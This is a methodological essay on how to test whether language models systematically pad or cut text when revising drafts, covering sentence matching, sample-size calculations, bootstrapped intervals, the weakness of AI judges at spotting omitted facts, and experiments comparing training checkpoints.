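ArgRewrite already contains human revisions, but the writers were revising their own work with an expert's comments. Human edits also don't necessarily improve a text. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people's edits to 45 scientific abstracts didn't significantly improve the measured qualities of the writing. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 improved individual sentences but had trouble with the structure of the whole abstract. A model's edits can therefore differ from people's because the model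 edits sentences better.

### Counting what changed

Length can't reveal a cut that an equally long addition offsets. Suppose a model revises this four-sentence draft:

The library opened in 1912. It has a slate roof. The reading room fills up on Saturdays. We want to open on Sundays.

The revision also has 23 words:

The library opened in 1912. The reading room fills up on Saturdays, and we want to open on Sundays. Sunday staff cost £9,000.

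To identify the changes, a program can first match sentences in the original with those in the revision. Huber and Niklaus did this with BERTAlign, a tool for pairing sentences with their translations, and sorted the matches into six types.

| Draft sentences | Revised sentences | Label | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | Copy or rephrase | The opening date |
| Several | One | Merge | The reading room and the Sunday request |
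| One | Several | Split | – |
| Several | Several | Fusion | – |
| One | None | Deletion | The slate roof |
| None | One | Addition | The cost of staff |

The program then compares the words within each match. Here the model added five words, counting the "and" in the merged sentence, and deleted five. The net change is zero, but the additions and deletions total ten words, or 43% of the draft's length.

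A sentence-matching tool designed for translation relies on sentences staying in roughly the same order, so it may record a moved sentence as a deletion and an addition. Searching the unmatched sentences for near-duplicates fixes most of these errors. Matching can also miss a fact lost when the model merges sentences, so the researcher needs to list the draft's facts and record which ones survive.

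Word-level changes also need grouping, since merging two sentences may involve deleting a full stop, adding "and" and changing a capital letter. *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (2026) tested whether models can tell which neighbouring changes belong together. The type of operation alone wasn't enough to determine this. GPT-5.5's answers became much more precise after software applied the known rules of the task to them.

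### How many drafts the test needs

The researcher should choose one main measure before looking at the results, because with twenty measures and the usual 5% threshold, one is likely to look biased by chance. The natural choice is the logarithm of the length ratio minus its ideal value, averaged over the padded draft and the draft with a gap, which gives one number per document.

The number of documents needed is

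n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s/δ)²

where s is the standard deviation of those numbers and δ is the smallest bias worth detecting. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding a bias of size δ. If s is 0.25 and δ is 0.05, which is about ten words in a 200-word paragraph, n is (2.8 × 5)², or 196. Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many documents.

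The value of s should come from a small pilot, because it varies a lot. In Cekini and colleagues' study of news articles, changes in length had a standard deviation of only about 4.5 percentage points.

Those 196 have to be separate documents. A researcher who makes five revisions of each of 40 documents has 200 revisions, but revisions of the same document tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the 200 revisions provide as much information as 200/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 91, independent ones.

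Running the same draft several times doesn't help much either. Suppose the 0.25 combines a standard deviation of 0.20 between documents with 0.15 between runs on the same document. Four runs per document would reduce the number of documents needed from 196 to about 143, but would require almost three times as many revisions.

Comparisons between comments, labels or models should use the same documents. If results under two comments have a correlation of 0.8 across documents, detecting a difference of 0.05 between them takes about 78 documents. It would take 392 per comment if each comment were tested on different documents.

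To calculate a confidence interval, the researcher draws 196 documents at random from the set, allowing repeats, and keeps all the revisions of each one drawn. The researcher then averages the results and repeats the whole procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Liao and colleagues resampled whole papers because their 77 paragraphs came from only 20 papers. Treating the paragraphs as independent would probably have made the intervals too narrow.

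Testing every combination of three versions, three lengths, five comments and three labels for all 196 documents would take 26,460 revisions. The basic test, with one length, one vague comment and no label, takes 588. The other factors can then vary one at a time.

### Why AI judges need checking

Software can count words and match sentences, but deciding whether a revision lost a fact or changed a claim takes judgment. Researchers often use another language model for this, although models are bad at detecting omissions.

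Rashkin and colleagues made three faulty copies of each of 326 short stories. They deleted a random sentence from one copy, swapped two neighbouring sentences in another, and machine-translated the third into German and back ten times. They asked eight models from 2022 to 2024 for feedback and told them to call a story perfect if it had no problems.

| Story | Share called perfect |
|---|---|
| Original | 23% |
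| One sentence deleted | 21% |
| Two sentences swapped | 15% |
| Translated back and forth | 13% |

The models rated stories with a missing sentence as perfect almost as often as intact ones. Some of those ratings were reasonable, because deleting a random sentence doesn't always leave a noticeable gap. Human judges agreed with a "perfect" rating 42% of the time for stories with a deleted sentence and 58% of the time for the originals. People could tell the two apart better than the models could, but not by much.

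Newer judges also have trouble detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues compared each faulty clinical note with an intact copy and recorded how often a judge gave the faulty one a lower score. Guessing would produce 50%. Across eight judge setups, the figure was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts and 50% to 63% for missing ones. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models miss deleted passages even when they have both versions of a document, although a simple comparison program can find them.

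Unequal detection can hide a bias. Suppose a judge catches 60% of removed facts and 90% of invented ones, with a false alarm rate of 5% for both, and reports each problem in 20% of revisions. The true rate is

(reported rate − false alarms)/(detection rate − false alarms)

which gives 27% for removals and 18% for inventions. The model looks balanced, but it loses facts half again as often as it invents them. The researcher can estimate the detection rates by planting known errors in some of the revisions.

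Errors are also harder for a judge to catch when the surrounding text has changed, as it usually has in a revision. *Same Change, Different Meaning* planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "some streams" to "all streams". Judges saw the changed sentence once in the otherwise unchanged passage and once in a passage where a model had reworded everything else. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages without the rewording and 60 of 77 with it. Across the four judges, rewording raised the false approval rate by 23 to 60 percentage points.

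A short checklist that included negation, frequency and certainty reduced DeepSeek's false approvals to one in 78. The experiment didn't measure how many faithful paraphrases the checklist would wrongly reject, so a researcher who uses a checklist should also test it on faithful paraphrases.

The best way so far to catch missing facts is to list the facts and check them one at a time. Fox and colleagues' judge, using a single prompt that did this, flagged 37% of the notes that lacked a fact and 6% of complete notes. That is still a poor result, but the judge had to work out from a transcript which facts mattered. In the test proposed here, the researcher already knows what the editor planted and can often search for it directly, as with the £9,000.

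An overall quality score is a poor substitute for measuring the lean directly. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), AI judges chose the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the pairs where they picked a winner. After the researchers used a word counter to bring the summaries to the same target length, the figure fell to 57%. A judge like this would favour a model that lengthens drafts. General similarity scores aren't reliable either. Laban and colleagues found that such scores, including GPT-5.4's ratings, explained at most 25% of the variation in the scores from their purpose-built software.

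People should check some of a judge's labels even when the judge seems to work. Liao and colleagues used a judge to decide whether authors had overstated their claims, then had two doctoral students label 40 of the claims. The students agreed with none of the judge's 12 "overstated" labels, so the researchers drew no conclusions from that judge.

### Controls that existing benchmarks already have

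Several benchmarks include part of this test, but none of those described here combines planted padding, planted gaps and vague comments in ordinary prose.

| Source | Useful control | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| *Judging Is Not Enumerating* | Planted extras, planted omissions and correct originals | Prose |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Planted deletions and intact originals | Planted padding, and revisions of the stories |
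| Chen and colleagues | Vague and specific requests for the same report | Specific requests to cut |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Human revisions, and requests with and without expert comments | Drafts with a known right edit |
| *When Models Edit Too Much* | Planted faults with a known smallest repair | Prose |
| Jiang and colleagues | Exact requests to add and to cut | Vague requests |

*When Models Edit Too Much* measures excess editing only in repairs that work. Otherwise, a model that fails to fix anything could score well by changing very little. The equivalent for prose is to count unnecessary edits only in revisions that fix the planted fault.

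Most large editing benchmarks are designed to avoid vague instructions. *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs* (2025), for example, contains more than 30,000 tasks with explicit instructions. A researcher could reuse the texts and replace each instruction with "This isn't quite working", but many of the tasks would have no known right answer.

### Testing the cause

To find out where a bias comes from, a researcher would run the test on checkpoints from successive stages of one model's training. OLMo is a good candidate because checkpoints from each stage are public.

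The experiment by Jiang and colleagues is the nearest existing example, and it shows how hard base models are to test. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B hardly changed the length of a text when given a range of requests to delete words. The instruction-tuned Llama mostly followed them. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, the share of revisions that moved further from the target fell from 47% to 14%, but the share that left the length unchanged rose from 36% to 50%.

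A base model that doesn't shorten a text after a vague comment may be ignoring the comment. Jiang and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. For Llama, it also can't separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference training.

Every checkpoint should get the same plain prompt and the same few revision examples, since a base model needs examples to identify the task. One example should lengthen the text, one should shorten it and one should keep its length the same, in an order that varies between requests. A checkpoint's lean can be measured fairly only if it can follow exact requests both to lengthen and to shorten text.

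Comparing checkpoints would show when a bias appears, but not which preferences caused it. To find the cause, the researcher would train several copies of the same instruction-tuned model on different selections from one set of comparisons. Suppose the set has 10,000 comparisons, the longer output won 6,000 of them, and each copy is trained on 6,600 of the 10,000.

| Training data | Longer output won | Shorter output won |
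|---|---|---|
| Original balance | 3,960 | 2,640 |
| Equal balance | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| Reversed balance | 2,640 | 3,960 |

Selecting comparisons is better than switching the winner and loser, because switching would also teach the model to prefer worse writing. A fourth copy gets the same amount of further instruction tuning but no preference data, to show the effect of extra training alone. *Reviser* is a good example of such matched training, because both of its editing models learned from the same examples in the same order.

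| Possible cause | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The base model already has the bias | The base model can add and cut on request but has no bias |
| Instruction tuning | The bias first appears after this stage | The bias is the same before and after |
| Raters' preference for length | Revisions are longest with the original balance and shortest with the reversed one | All three balances give the same lengths |
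| Another preference, such as a favoured style | All three copies differ from the one without preference data | Preference data makes no difference |
| Failure to notice gaps | The bias disappears when comments name the fault | The model still cuts too much when told what is missing |
| Poor control of length | Exact requests produce errors in the same direction | The model follows exact requests accurately |

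More than one of these causes could be real. For example, if the bias appears after instruction tuning and doubles after preference training, both stages contribute. Some comparisons should also be between revisions of the same draft, because a preference learned from fresh answers may not affect editing. Work by Ziegenbein and colleagues suggests that training on edits can change how a model edits.

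"The same lengths" needs a definition before the experiment starts. One rule is to count two results as the same only if the confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between −0.05 and +0.05. This is better than relying on a lack of statistical significance, because a test that is too small can miss a large difference.

The number of training runs matters as much as the number of drafts. Testing one trained copy of a model on 196 documents measures that copy precisely, but another copy trained on the same data with a different random seed might behave differently, so each selection of data needs several runs. If copies trained on the same data differ as much as copies trained on different data, the experiment hasn't shown that the preferences caused the difference.
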